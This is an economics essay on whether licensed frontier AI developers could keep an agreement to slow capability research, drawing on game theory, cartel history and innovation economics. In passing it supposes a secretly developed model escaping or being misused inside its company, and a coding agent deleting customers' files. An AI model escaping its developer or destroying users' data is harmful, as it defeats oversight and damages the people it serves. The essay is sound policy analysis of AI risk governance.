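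If the frontier is already far above the safety threshold, the leader won't wait. It would give up too much growth, and the danger would continue during the pause because, in this game, existing models remain dangerous until safety catches up. An agreement is therefore easier to start early and between developers at a similar level. A developer that is clearly ahead has the most to lose from an agreement, and its rivals have an obvious motive to propose one.

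### Progress that rivals cannot see

Developers keep their newest models private for some time before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it, and rivals learn of the capability only at deployment. With *g* at one half, a firm that breaks the agreement and stays hidden for six months gains three months' worth of full-speed work. Its rival can start racing after finding out but cannot close the gap.

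The table applies their formula to the illustrative growth rates above, with a discount rate of 8% a year.

| Hazard when the leader is above the threshold | What can last if each firm sees the other at once | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% a year | Racing only | None |
| 2.1% a year | Racing or pacing | About 7 months |
| 3% a year | Racing or pacing | About 6 years |
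| Above 5% a year | Pacing only | Any lag |

The six-year lag is based on growth rates of a few per cent, which describe a slow industry. If every rate in the example were ten times as high, including the hazard and the discount rate, each lag would be a tenth as long. The agreement could then withstand about seven months of secrecy in the 3% row and three weeks in the 2.1% row.

"Any lag" doesn't guarantee pacing at high hazards. Under the weaker test that Fudenberg and Koh apply here, once there is a lag, both firms racing for ever is also an equilibrium at every level of hazard. The hazard depends on whichever firm is in front, so a firm that slows while its rival races on loses profit without reducing the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a hidden model creates no risk until its developer deploys it. If a model could escape or be misused inside the company, secrecy would be more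 dangerous than the table suggests, although the developer would also have more reason to be careful.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, seeing a rival's capability makes disaster more likely because each team chooses only once, which corresponds to an infinite *k* in the repeated game. When firms can keep responding to what they see, the prospect of a response deters cheating.

Seeing a rival's actions sooner does not always help developers keep to an agreement. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that cannot restart once they stop, and each suspects that the other may never stop. The two could agree to stop on the same day. But if each would quickly learn that the other had stopped, each does better to continue until that happens, so neither stops.

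Their numerical example is a very dangerous race in which each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the time units are years, a joint stop is possible when news of a stop takes more than 28 months on average to arrive. If the delay is between 7 and 28 months, both firms always race to disaster. Below 7 months, a firm is willing to stop first because a willing rival would follow quickly. In the example, the problem disappears if each firm thinks the chance that its rival is willing to stop is above about 12%. Licensees that have worked under common rules for a few years would presumably trust each other more than that, though hostile states might not.

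### One developer keeps its promise

An agreement may also partly fail, with one developer keeping to the slower pace after the others have gone back to racing. In Gan's main scenario, one developer cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the share the common rule would set. Its two rivals cut their shares from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three had followed the rule, it would have fallen to 6%. One developer's restraint achieves about 27% of the risk reduction that full compliance would.

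Under Gan's contest formula, this lowers the developer's chance of winning the prize from one in three to about one in eighty. The developer still gets its share of the other half of the industry's value, but about four years later than its rivals.

Smaller cuts in research are only slightly more effective for their size. If the developer cuts research to 10%, its rivals go to 46% and the risk falls to 68%. That reduction in risk is 30% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to everyone. The developer also can't count on its rivals to slow down. In Gan's model, they respond to a slight slowdown by slowing too only if the contest prize is large compared with what each developer gets regardless of who wins. Otherwise, they speed up.

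These results come from a game in which nobody can retaliate or reward, so they are a pessimistic guide to what one developer's example might achieve. Gan's model leaves out the possibility that a developer publicly slows down for three months and offers to stay at the slower pace if others join. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, such an offer could move both firms from racing to pacing, provided it was visible and the developer could withdraw it.

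### How long real cartels last

Some cartels have lasted many years despite the risk of cheating. Levenstein and Suslow compared large samples of cartels from several countries and periods and found average lifespans of 3.7 to 10 years. About half of the cartels lasted less than five years, many of them less than one, but between 12% and 37% lasted more than ten. A cartel of aluminium phosphide makers collapsed within a year in 1990 because a major producer refused to cooperate, while the De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before it first broke down.

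Cartels typically last about five years, but three developers would have to keep to Gan's common rule for 69 months, or almost six years. Because the danger rises with capability, a breakdown in the fifth year would come at a bad time. Price cartels often collapse and form again. Copper producers, for example, formed five cartels between 1888 and 1968, which lasted 2, 4, 6, 4 and 19 years. AI developers could also make a new agreement after a breakdown, but they would start from whatever capabilities they had reached while racing.

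Levenstein and Suslow acknowledge that the averages are uncertain. Many of the cartels in their samples are known only because prosecutors caught them, and nobody knows whether the ones that weren't caught were similar. Dates are uncertain too. In one sample of legal international cartels from 1920 to 1939, the average life is 3.7 years counting only those that ended before the Second World War, but 8.3 years counting all of them.

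Cheating breaks up cartels less often than the theory suggests. Cartels end most often because new firms enter the market or because members cannot agree on new terms when conditions change. For a pace agreement, agreeing on new terms may be the harder of these two problems. Members of a price cartel can at least see the market price, but developers would have to keep renegotiating a speed limit based on safety research that they may interpret differently. Both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's game can see the "safety threshold", but no one can currently measure such a threshold in practice.

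Cartels that last tend to watch their members closely instead of relying on punishment. Some sell through a joint agency, and others have members report regularly to one another or to a third party. Executives set the policy, while managers below them handle the monitoring and day-to-day bargaining. The German steel cartel's original agreement had no penalties for cheating. Producers and their customers each had a central organisation, and this gave the producers such good information that cheating seems not to have been a problem.

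Some evidence points the other way. American export cartels that sold through a joint agency lasted about 4.5 years, compared with 7.4 years for those whose members shipped separately. Levenstein and Suslow suspect that some of the second group were not really fixing prices, so they had less to disagree about.

Good information also prevents mistaken punishment. Members of a price cartel who see the price fall may be unable to tell whether someone has cheated or demand has dropped. Some economists think they start price wars anyway, because ignoring such drops would invite cheating. An AI developer whose new model is unexpectedly good might have broken the agreement or had a lucky idea. If its rivals responded by racing, a lucky idea could start the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

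In a later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2011) found that international cartels with a compensation scheme (a plan for dealing with changes in demand) were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up, though retaliation may not have been the cause, since a cartel in trouble will have more cheats to punish. For developers, the equivalent of such a scheme might be a rule, agreed beforehand, that a licensee which makes a sudden advance waits three months before building on it and receives something in return.

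Levenstein and Suslow also found that market interest rates had no significant effect on how long cartels lasted, but that changes in individual firms' discount rates did. This fits the repeated-game condition. The main worry is that a licensee running out of money would break the agreement, because it cares least about profits several years away.

### What a licence would add

Most of the cartels in these samples had no outside body to enforce their agreements. Where cartels were legal, members could meet openly and fine one another, but they generally could not ask a court to enforce the agreement. A licensing authority could inspect developers and punish those that cheated. The closest comparison in the 2006 survey is with Japanese export cartels of the late 1960s and early 1970s, which had active state support and lasted ten years on average, the longest of any sample. This evidence covers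 only one country's export cartels, and Levenstein and Suslow left out cartels run by governments, such as OPEC, because those have different aims and powers.

The authority's greatest advantage is that it can punish a developer that cheats without anyone having to race. It can also take away the profits from a secret lead, which rivals cannot do. In the numerical example, a cheating developer that kept its lead earned 11 per period after discovery, and no discount factor *d* could make the agreement hold. If it lost its licence and earned nothing, the agreement would hold with a *d* of at least 0.38 when detection took one period, or 0.72 when it took three.

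The punishment needn't be certain either. Suppose *d* is 0.9, detection takes three periods, and a developer that cheats and escapes punishment keeps earning 11. A 30% chance of losing the licence would then be enough to deter cheating.

Inspection makes *k* smaller. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company could do this by reporting on models before release. Inspectors could also put meters on the chips, since large training runs need a lot of computing power. But a meter that recorded only how much computing power a developer used would miss most cheating, because developers use the same chips for research and for serving customers. Under Gan's common rule, they keep all their chips busy but shift nearly all of them to serving customers. The authority would need to know what each large job was for.

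It would also need to measure small amounts of research computing. Gan's formula for arrival dates implies that a developer that raised the share of its computing power used for research from the permitted 0.06% to 0.5% would finish in about 51 months instead of 69, a lead of a year and a half.

A looser limit is much easier to police. Under the rule that allows at most 12 months' delay, each developer may spend 7.7% of its computing power on research. A developer that secretly doubled this share would gain only about five months, and it would have to hide more than seventeen times as much computing power as in the stricter case. An agreement that inspectors can enforce may therefore leave a much higher probability of catastrophe, 47% instead of 6% in Gan's scenario.

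Even perfect metering of computing power would not detect a more efficient training method, which could let a developer advance faster without using more chips. Before a model's release, inspectors would therefore have to test what it can do as well as measure the computing power used to train it.

Licensees may not believe the threat of revocation if there are few of them. Closing one of only two would create a monopoly, and if government departments and hospitals run on its models, closing it may do more immediate damage than the cheating did. A company that expects the authority to back down will treat its licence as permanent. A milder penalty would be more believable, such as a six-month ban on capability research, long enough to cancel the lead gained by cheating. But any penalty would come too late if the secret project itself caused the catastrophe.

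## Does market power speed up or slow down innovation?

A closed market could change the pace of AI development even if the licensees never discussed it. Companies protected from new competitors may earn more money to spend on research but have less reason to do it. Economists have argued since the 1940s about which of these effects matters more. Most of them were looking for ways to increase innovation, but their answers are just as useful for slowing it down.

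### The case for large, protected firms

The classic defence of big business comes from Schumpeter's *Capitalism, Socialism, and Democracy* (1950; first edition 1942). He argued that the competition that matters comes from new products and methods, which can wipe out existing firms, rather than from price cuts. He called this process creative destruction. Because a firm's new plant may become obsolete before it has paid for itself, the firm needs some protection to invest, such as patents, secrecy, or prices high enough to recover the money quickly. At any one moment, these protections look like ordinary restraints on trade, but Schumpeter thought they could speed up progress, just as brakes let people drive faster.

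Schumpeter credited large companies, not firms in freely competitive markets, with the progress in the goods that had improved most. He also thought large firms had better methods and stronger finances.

The argument that firms need monopoly profits to fund innovation has weakened over time, because firms with good ideas can now raise money from outside investors. Vipra and Korinek put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $10 billion, and OpenAI did not need monopoly profits to get it.

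Schumpeter's defence of market power largely excludes a licensed cartel. He did not defend the "ordinary cartel", which raises prices without improving anyone's methods. He also relied on newcomers to keep large firms alert, writing that the threat of competition "disciplines before it attacks". He thought lasting monopolies were very rare without government protection, which a licence would provide. He wrote that a cartel covering the whole economy might sabotage all progress, or might achieve everything people expect of competition at a lower cost.

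In one passage, Schumpeter comes close to making the case for a pace agreement. He suggested that cartels might in the end produce more growth than an uncontrolled rush "studded with catastrophes". But he meant slumps and business failures, from which an economy recovers.

### What a protected monopolist gains

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, asked how much the same innovation is worth to firms in different markets. He defined a monopoly as a market that nobody else can enter, where only the monopolist can invent. He thought a firm was closer to competition if newcomers could attack its temporary lead. Licensed AI developers would fit his definition of monopoly if they acted as one firm and licensing kept everyone else out.

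Suppose customers buy 100 − *P* units of a product at price *P*, and each unit costs 60 to make. An innovation would cut that cost to 50.

A monopolist with a cost of 60 does best by charging 80. It sells 20 units and earns 20 on each, or 400 in total. If the innovation cut its cost to 50, the monopolist would charge 75, sell 25 units and earn 625, so the innovation is worth 225 to it.

In a competitive market, the price is 60, customers buy 40 units and nobody earns rent. An inventor could license the new method to all the producers for a royalty of 10 per unit and earn 400. The producers would not pay more, because they could go back to the old method.

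The monopolist gains less because most of its 625 replaces profit it was already earning, which economists call the replacement effect. Both gains are below the value to society, which is 450 if the price falls to the new cost. Customers would save 10 on each of the 40 units they already buy and get another 50 of benefit from buying ten more. Arrow concluded that even competitive markets do too little research, and monopolies do less still.

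A monopolist's incentive to innovate is closer to a competitive inventor's when the innovation is larger. If the innovation cut the cost from 60 to 10, the monopolist would charge 55 and earn 2,025, a gain of 1,625. An inventor in the competitive market could set a royalty that also made the price 55, and would earn the whole 2,025. The monopolist's incentive is therefore 80% of the competitive inventor's, compared with 56% for the small innovation. Arrow proved that this ratio always rises with the size of the innovation. If the same holds for AI, a closed market would discourage minor improvements more than big leaps in capability, but the big leaps are what worry advocates of a slowdown.

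His proof also applies only to innovations that make an existing product cheaper, while a new AI model is usually a better product. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that the ranking can then reverse. In one of its models, if the new product is better than the old one, a monopolist selling both has more reason to innovate than a firm that would have to compete with the old product's seller. This is probably because the monopolist can set both prices together, so the old product doesn't undercut the new one.

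### When someone else might get there first

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that a monopolist has more reason to innovate than anyone else if a newcomer could take the innovation instead. Griffith and Van Reenen explain in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (2021) that the monopolist is then comparing keeping its monopoly with facing competition, and that firms earn less in total when they compete.

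If an entrant patents the new method in the example, its cost is 50 while the incumbent's is still 60. The entrant can then charge just under 60, take all 40 sales and earn 400, leaving the incumbent with nothing. If the incumbent gets the patent first, it keeps its monopoly and earns 625. The innovation is therefore worth more to the incumbent (625) than to the entrant (400), which is called the pre-emption effect.

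*Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* summarizes their thesis as implying that an incumbent might win the patent even if it is worse at research than the entrant. If developing the method cost the incumbent 500 and the entrant only 350, the incumbent would still be willing to pay more than the entrant could earn back.

A simple formula connects this result with the replacement effect. Let *q* be the probability that an entrant will take the innovation if the incumbent does not. Without the innovation, the incumbent expects (1 − *q*) × 400. With it, the incumbent earns 625. The innovation is therefore worth

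625 − (1 − *q*) × 400 = 225 + 400*q*

An incumbent with no risk of losing its market values the innovation at 225, and one certain to lose its market without the innovation values it at 625. The incumbent values the innovation more than the entrant does once *q*, the probability of that loss, is above about 44%.

This formula assumes that the incumbent can secure the innovation by paying for it. Real research is less certain and may take years to succeed. Until someone succeeds, the incumbent keeps earning 400 a period and the entrant earns nothing, so the entrant may be in more of a hurry than the incumbent.

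For licensed AI developers, *q* depends on outsiders and on the other licensees. A licence lowers *q* by keeping outsiders away, and a pace agreement that everyone trusts lowers it further. But if outsiders can get around the licence, the licensees may have a stronger motive to hurry than they would in a competitive market, because they have rents to lose.

### Firms that are level and firms that are behind

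The examples so far have one incumbent or many identical firms. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) models industries with two firms, which are either level in technology or one step apart. It measures competition by how little the firms collude on price when they are level. When one firm is ahead, it undercuts the other instead of colluding.

Suppose two firms that each have a cost of 60 collude to charge the monopoly price and earn 200 each. If one cuts its cost to 50, it takes the market and earns 400, a gain of 200. Had they been competing, each would have started with zero profit, and the gain would have been 400. Collusion therefore halves the gain from pulling ahead. Aghion and colleagues call the stronger incentive to innovate under competition the escape-competition effect.

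Collusion has the opposite effect on a firm that has fallen behind, because it increases the reward for catching up. The firm earns nothing while it is behind. If it catches up, both firms have a cost of 50, and it can expect to earn 312.5 when they collude again, half of the monopoly profit of 625. If the firms compete when they are level, it earns nothing at first from catching up and gains only a chance to pull ahead later.

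Which effect matters more depends on how long the firms stay level. If they collude well, they stay level for a long time because neither tries hard to pull ahead, and more competition would speed up innovation. When competition is already fierce, one firm soon pulls ahead and the other has little reason to catch up, so more competition slows innovation. Innovation can therefore rise and then fall as competition increases, in an inverted U.

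The equations also show when the inverted U disappears. Let *L* be the profit of a firm that is ahead. Let *c* be the share of that profit that a level firm would gain by pulling ahead, which is one half under perfect collusion and 1 under full competition. Let *h* be the rate at which a laggard catches up by copying, even if it does no research. A level firm innovates at the rate

*x* = √(*h*² + 2*cL*) − *h*

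and a laggard's own research adds

*y* = √(*h*² + *x*² + 2*L*) − *h* − *x*

to its rate of catching up. Less collusion means a higher *c*, which raises *x* and lowers *y*. The table gives the overall rate of innovation that follows from these formulas when *L* is 0.5. In each row, the rate without collusion is 100.

| How often a laggard would catch up by copying alone | No collusion | Partial collusion (*c* = 0.75) | Perfect collusion |
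|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 periods | 100 | 105 | 108 |
| About once in 3 periods | 100 | 102 | 99 |
| Once a period | 100 | 88 | 70 |

If copying is easy, perfect collusion slows innovation by 30%, because the firms are level most of the time and have little reason to pull ahead. If copying is hard, collusion speeds innovation up slightly, because it gives laggards a reason to catch up. The firms in this model agree only on price and still compete in research, which is called semi-collusion. An agreement that also covered research would affect *x* directly.

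### How good is the evidence?

Aghion and colleagues tested the idea on 311 British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by profit margins. Innovation followed an inverted U, peaking at margins of about 5% of sales and falling off on either side. By their preferred estimates, an industry with margins of 10% would produce about 36% less patented innovation than the same industry at the peak.

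Innovation can also affect margins, since a successful inventor earns more. To account for this, they used changes in competition caused by government policy, such as privatisation under Margaret Thatcher and the European single market, and found a similar curve. When they measured innovation by research spending instead, the curve had the same shape, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

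Griffith and Van Reenen describe the wider evidence as mixed. In earlier work with Richard Blundell, they found that British industries produced more innovations after becoming less concentrated or more open to imports. But within an industry, firms with larger market shares innovated more. They also warn that patents are a crude measure of innovation, because one may be worth billions and another very little.

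Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, objects to how this literature uses the word "competition". Many growth models represent more competition as faster imitation, and people unsurprisingly invent less when others can copy them at once. The objection has less force against the 2005 model because it varies how well level firms collude, which is close to what we want to know about licensed developers.

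Shapiro thinks the two classic positions are compatible. A firm has reason to innovate if it can win or protect profitable sales by offering customers something better, and if it can keep imitators from taking too much of the gain. A secure monopolist doesn't meet the first condition because its sales are safe anyway, and a firm whose rivals copy everything at once doesn't meet the second. He adds that firms can sometimes innovate better by combining their assets, which is a possible reason to allow a merger.

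Shapiro's main example is the merger between Genzyme and Novazyme, the only two companies developing enzyme replacement therapies for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. The US Federal Trade Commission decided not to challenge it, and its chairman explained in 2004 that economists had found no general causal link between competition and innovation. Shapiro would have presumed that ending the rivalry would slow the research, unless the companies could show a benefit that outweighed this.

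The evidence that market power slows innovation is strongest at the extreme, where a successful cartel would operate. Baker (2007), in *Beyond Schumpeter vs. Arrow*, quotes the economist Massimo Motta, who allows that some intermediate level of competition may be best for innovation. Motta's one firm conclusion is that a monopoly or a cartel does worse than competitive markets. Critics and advocates of collusion can therefore both accept that a closed, well-disciplined cartel would probably innovate more slowly.

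### Are AI developers level?

In mid-2023, Vipra and Korinek considered OpenAI the clear market leader, but thought Google's best model came close to GPT-4, OpenAI's best. Later accounts by Dean Ball and Cory Doctorow suggest that leads remain short. This market resembles the bottom row of the table, where collusion slows innovation most.

Two features of AI make the comparison uncertain. The model allows a leader to be only one step ahead, so the leader does no research. A real developer could keep doing research and extend its lead. And if AI systems take over much of the research, the developer with the best system may improve faster than others can copy it. The industry would then move towards the top row, where the leader has little to fear and collusion mainly encourages those behind it. In that case, an agreement on price alone would do little to slow the race.

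### Google's chatbot and the Bell System

Google is a recent example of a protected firm that hesitated. Its researchers developed the Transformer, the design on which today's language models are based. In May 2021 it demonstrated LaMDA, a model built for conversation, but over the next 18 months, when it had no prominent rival, it did not turn LaMDA into a product for the general public. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public less than four months later, in March 2023.

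The timing fits the formula above. Google earned most of its revenue from ads around search results, and people have fewer links to click when a chatbot answers their question directly. While *q* seemed low, a chatbot would mostly have replaced Google's own profits, but ChatGPT made *q* look much higher.

But the timing does not prove that Google was protecting its rents. A careful company with no rents might also have waited, because a false answer may do more damage to a company that people trust for facts than to a start-up, and because a chatbot's answer takes more computing power than an ordinary search. No one knows when Google would have released a chatbot if OpenAI had not.

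People who think monopoly helps innovation often cite AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network through the Bell System until 1984. Its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor in 1947. AT&T had a secure income, so it could wait many years for research to become profitable. It could also bear the losses from many failed projects, which fits Arrow's remark that a large corporation with many small projects acts as its own insurance company.

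Bell's record supports the general case less than it seems to. The United States had no competitive telephone industry at the time to compare it with. AT&T was also closely regulated, and a 1956 antitrust settlement required it to license its existing patents to other companies, so they could build on its discoveries. In its own market, however, it largely prevented customers from connecting other companies' equipment to the network until regulators overruled it in 1968.

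Google and Bell were both better at discovery than one would expect of a complacent monopolist, but both had reasons to delay or block products that threatened their existing business. A licensed AI developer might behave the same way. Slow releases would reduce the danger if most of it comes from public use of a model. But if the danger begins when a company trains a model and uses it internally, a rich company that funds long-term research could create that danger without releasing anything.

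### When slower is the aim

In most industries, slower innovation counts against market power. Griffith and Van Reenen note that firms can do too much research when they are mainly trying to take one another's customers, but that most studies find a larger effect from firms learning from others' discoveries without paying for them, which leaves society with less research than it should have. Advocates of restraint in AI favour slower innovation because they think the hazard externality outweighs what others gain from faster progress. They can therefore agree with an antitrust economist who predicts that a cartel would slow innovation, and still support the cartel.

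Economists also occasionally find that racing to be first can be wasteful even when it isn't dangerous. Hopenhayn and Squintani found that weaker patent rights could bring welfare gains of 46% by reducing competition, which leads firms to wait longer before they patent.

A cartel might also slow safety research. Some safety work makes a product better, and the replacement effect applies to that work as it does to other innovations. Suppose that the innovation in the example left the cost at 60 but made an AI model more reliable, so that every customer would pay 10 more per unit. The gains would be the same as before, 225 for the protected monopolist and 400 for an innovator in a competitive market. Similarly, a company has less reason to stop its coding agent from deleting customers' files if those customers can't switch to a competitor.

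Research that mainly reduces the risk of a catastrophe is different because competing developers capture little of its value. Suppose a new test for dangerous behaviour would cost 200 to develop and would save each of three licensees 90 in expected losses. None of them would pay for it alone, but it is worth 270 to the three together. Arrow thought private firms were especially likely to neglect basic research, whose results are useful mainly for further research. Much safety research is of this kind. Shapiro accepts that a merger may encourage innovation when each firm's research would otherwise benefit its rivals. But the three licensees could get the same benefit by sharing the cost of the test, without merging or fixing prices.

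Even so, protected managers may simply work less hard. Griffith and Van Reenen quote the economist John Hicks's remark that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". This would be a serious problem for a pace agreement, because in Gan's model delay helps only if safety research stays productive. If safety researchers also worked less hard, the industry would spend longer with dangerous models without learning much more about them.

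Licensees could try to avoid this by limiting capability research while continuing to compete on safety. But a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both capability and safety, so an agreement would have to specify whether developing it counts as capability research.

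## Does an agreement on price have the same effect as an agreement on research?

Suppose three licensed developers agree on what to charge for their models but say nothing about research. Each customer now brings in more profit. The developers can no longer attract customers by charging less, but they can still attract them with better models. This makes research more profitable, so they may do more of it than when they also competed on price.

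Steen and Sørgard (2009), in *Semicollusion*, explain the logic with the example of advertising. Let *N* firms charge the same price, and let *M* be their total profit before they pay for advertising. If each firm's share of sales equals its share of the advertising, each will spend

*M*(*N* − 1)/*N*²

Three firms each spend two ninths of *M*, or two thirds in total, trying to take customers from one another. If a price agreement raises *M* by $30 million, they spend $20 million of the increase on more advertising. In AI, developers would probably spend much of that money on better models instead.

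### Price cartels that raced

German coal producers formed a legal cartel in 1919 that fixed total output and gave each member a quota in proportion to its capacity. Members built more capacity to get larger quotas, until the industry could produce about 25% more than it did at the height of the boom. Norway's three cement makers used a similar rule and also raced to add capacity. By the early 1960s, they were unhappy enough to see large benefits in merging. AI developers that divided customers in proportion to computing power might well race to buy chips.

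*Disadvantageous Semicollusion* (Fershtman and Gandal, 1994) models two firms that compete on research, which lowers their production costs, but then collude on sales. A firm's share of those sales depends on what it would have earned without the agreement, so the firm with lower costs gets a larger share. Research that lowers the cost of each unit by *x* costs *λx*²/2, so a higher *λ* means more expensive research.

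The table gives the results of their formulas for two values of *λ*, with full competition set at 100. The last row uses the same profit formula with a fixed share of one half.

| What the two firms do | Research (*λ* = 1.2) | Profit (*λ* = 1.2) | Research (*λ* = 2) | Profit (*λ* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete on everything | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Collude on sales, with shares that depend on research | 121 | 84 | 117 | 109 |
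| Collude on sales, with each firm always getting half | 45 | 217 | 50 | 140 |

When research can win a firm a larger share, colluding firms do about a fifth more of it than competitors would. If research is cheap, they spend so much on it that they end up poorer than if they had competed. They still collude because they set sales after paying for the research, and at that point colluding always raises their profits. When shares are fixed, each firm is in much the same position as Arrow's protected monopolist, and colluding firms do at most half as much research as competitors would.

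In the model by Aghion and colleagues, by contrast, price collusion gave level firms less reason to pull ahead. The results differ because the leader in that model stops colluding and takes the whole market, so collusion adds nothing to what it wins. In Fershtman and Gandal's model, the agreement continues after one firm takes the lead, and the leader gets a larger share of the higher profits.

The result can also reverse when research might fail. Steen and Sørgard describe a 2002 model by Arijit Mukherjee in which a firm becomes a monopolist if it alone succeeds. If success is unlikely, firms that collude on sales may do less research than firms that compete, presumably because collusion raises what they earn if nobody succeeds but not what a lone winner earns. A price agreement among AI developers might therefore encourage steady improvements that win customers from one another, and discourage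 research with a small chance of a breakthrough that would end the agreement.

Brod and Shivakumar (1999), in *Advantageous Semi‐Collusion*, assume that some of each firm's findings leak to the other. They found that a cartel whose members still compete on research can leave both firms and customers better off, or both worse off. If the firms' products differ and enough knowledge leaks, each firm gains from the other's extra research, which makes the cartel profitable. But as Steen and Sørgard report, the cartel does more research than competitors would, however much knowledge leaks. So even when the cartel benefits both firms and customers, it would not slow the race.

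Most of these models treat research as a way to cut costs, but AI developers mainly want better products. Steen and Sørgard knew of only one study of semi-collusion with product innovation, by Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes. In its simulations, price collusion led firms to invest more in quality, and customers gained more from better products than they lost from higher prices.

### What price-fixing firms did

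The best evidence on real cartels comes from Kang (2025), *Price-Fixing Cartels and Firm Innovation*. He collected all 461 known cartel cases outside finance that US authorities uncovered between 1975 and 2016, which involved 1,818 firms. He compared the colluding firms with others in the same broad industry but a different market, over the four years before and after each cartel formed.

Colluding firms increased their patent filings by 28% relative to the comparison firms, or about 13 patents a year for the average firm. Filings of the most cited patents rose by 20%. Colluding firms with public accounts spent 16% more on research, about $76 million a year each, so they weren't just patenting ideas they would previously have kept secret. The colluding firms also patented in more fields.

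It is less clear what happened after the cartels broke up. Kang writes that innovation returned to its earlier level. He estimates that patents and research spending each fell by about 7% in the four years after a breakup, but neither fall is statistically distinguishable from no change. Patents weighted by citations fell by about 27%, which is statistically significant. Kang expected a slow decline because firms do not abandon projects halfway through when a cartel ends.

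The increase came almost entirely from strong cartels, whose members held a large share of their industry's patents or sales. These filed 34% more patents, while weak cartels showed no significant change. The effect was also concentrated in industries that patented heavily or were growing fast. Frontier AI is growing fast, and a closed group of licensees would be a strong cartel.

Kang tried to separate the effect of extra money from the effect of belonging to a cartel. When a cartel raises the market price, competitors outside it can charge more too. These competitors increased their patents by about 6%, so he attributes at least a quarter of the effect to the extra money and up to three quarters to managers' confidence in future profits. But he didn't measure confidence directly, and semi-collusion could explain part of that three quarters, because cartel members have to win customers with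 a better product while outsiders can just charge slightly less than the cartel.

Kang warns that his results do not prove that collusion caused the innovation. Larger firms are more likely to join cartels, and firms may collude when they already expect a promising few years. The study also includes only cartels that were caught. Still, its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that firms generally innovate less once they stop competing on price.

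Evidence from the drug industry suggests the opposite. Makers of branded drugs used to pay generic manufacturers to delay cheap copies, until a 2013 US Supreme Court ruling made such deals legally riskier. According to research described on VoxEU, companies that the ruling exposed to competition started more trials of new drugs, although fewer new firms may have entered some areas. The payments had protected a company's profits from an existing drug, so it didn't have to develop a better one to keep them. The price-fixing companies Kang studied may still have competed for one another's customers.

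### Secure profits and profits still to be won

The same distinction decides whether higher profits speed up the race in Gan's model. The contest prize's share of the industry's final value is

*p* = Prize / (Prize + *N* × Base)

Base is what every developer earns, whoever wins. With Gan's values of 3 for Prize, 1 for Base and 3 for *N*, *p* is 0.5 and the racing hurdle is the familiar 8.3% a month. Other values in the same formula give:

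- about 10.8% if the prize doubles
- about 5.8% if the base doubles
- 8.3% again if both double.

Doubling the whole industry's profits therefore has no effect on the race. Developers race harder if most of the extra profit goes to the leader, and less hard if most of it is shared among all of them.

Gan ran the model with three prize shares, keeping the sensitivity of the contest the same. The research and catastrophe figures in the table are his, and the prizes and hurdles follow from the formula.

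| Prize share | Prize if Base is 1 | Racing hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 4.5% | 8.4% | 49% |
| 50% | 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 9 | 12.0% | 95%, the maximum | 81% |

The three developers could move from the middle row to the top one by sharing profits. If they agree that the winner will put half its prize into a pool that all three divide equally, the prize falls from 3 to 1.5, the base rises from 1 to 1.5, and the prize share falls to 25%. The probability of catastrophe drops from 75% to 49%, nearly as low as the 47% under a common rule that allows a year's delay. But the developers have to believe that the winner will pay, and it may be hard to force a company to pay when it has just built the most powerful AI in the world.

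A price agreement would mainly raise the prize if customers mostly buy the best model, but it would mainly raise the base if the models are similar and customers stay with the one they have. Dean Ball and Cory Doctorow both describe customers who move quickly to a better model, which suggests that much of the extra profit would go to whoever was ahead.

Gan leaves out what developers earn from customers before the contest ends, and a price agreement would raise those earnings immediately. Higher earnings could slow the race, because developers would have more to lose in a catastrophe and less reason to replace models that already make money.

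But a price agreement could also free computing power for research. Developers who raise prices sell less, and the chips that served those customers can train models instead. In Gan's main scenario, customers get 45% of the computing power. If an agreement cut sales by a third and the freed chips went to research, research's share would rise from 50% to 65%. The takeoff period would then end about six weeks sooner, according to his formula for arrival dates.

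Unlike an agreement on price, an agreement on the pace of research should make existing models cheaper while customers wait for better ones, because more computing power would go to serving customers. Under Gan's common rule, nearly 95% does, more than twice as much as in the race. Prices may not fall if the developers fix them as well.

### When firms choose their research together

Agreements on research do not always reduce the amount of research firms do. In the standard model, by Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin (1988), two firms do research that lowers their costs and then compete for customers. Steen and Sørgard set out the model's equations. When one firm's research lowers its own cost by a dollar, some of the improvement leaks out and lowers its rival's cost by a fraction *f* of a dollar.

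One firm's research therefore takes customers from its rival but gives the rival some free knowledge. The two effects cancel out when *f* is one half. If less than half leaks, each firm's research hurts the other, so firms that choose together do less research than firms that choose separately. If more than half leaks, they do more, because each counts the benefit to the other.

When the firms choose separately, each does research in proportion to

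(2 − *f*) / [*K* − (2 − *f*)(1 + *f*)]

and when they choose together, in proportion to

(1 + *f*) / [*K* − (1 + *f*)²]

where *K* is larger when research is more expensive. With *K* = 9, choosing together reduces research by 40% if a fifth of it leaks, and increases it by 78% if four fifths does.

It is hard to say whether *f* is above or below one half for AI. Rivals catch up within months, which suggests that a lot of knowledge leaks, but some of them may be making the same discoveries independently. Timing also matters. If a developer earns much of its profit in the first few months after a release, knowledge that reaches its rivals later does little to help them compete for that profit. In the model, *f* could therefore be low even if every developer has the same techniques a year later.

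The terms of an agreement can also change *f*. Steen and Sørgard describe work by Morton Kamien and colleagues on research joint ventures whose members share everything they find, which sets *f* at 1. With *K* still at 9, two firms do 52% more research in such a venture than they do separately with a fifth of their research leaking. Licensees that pooled their capability research could therefore speed up the race.

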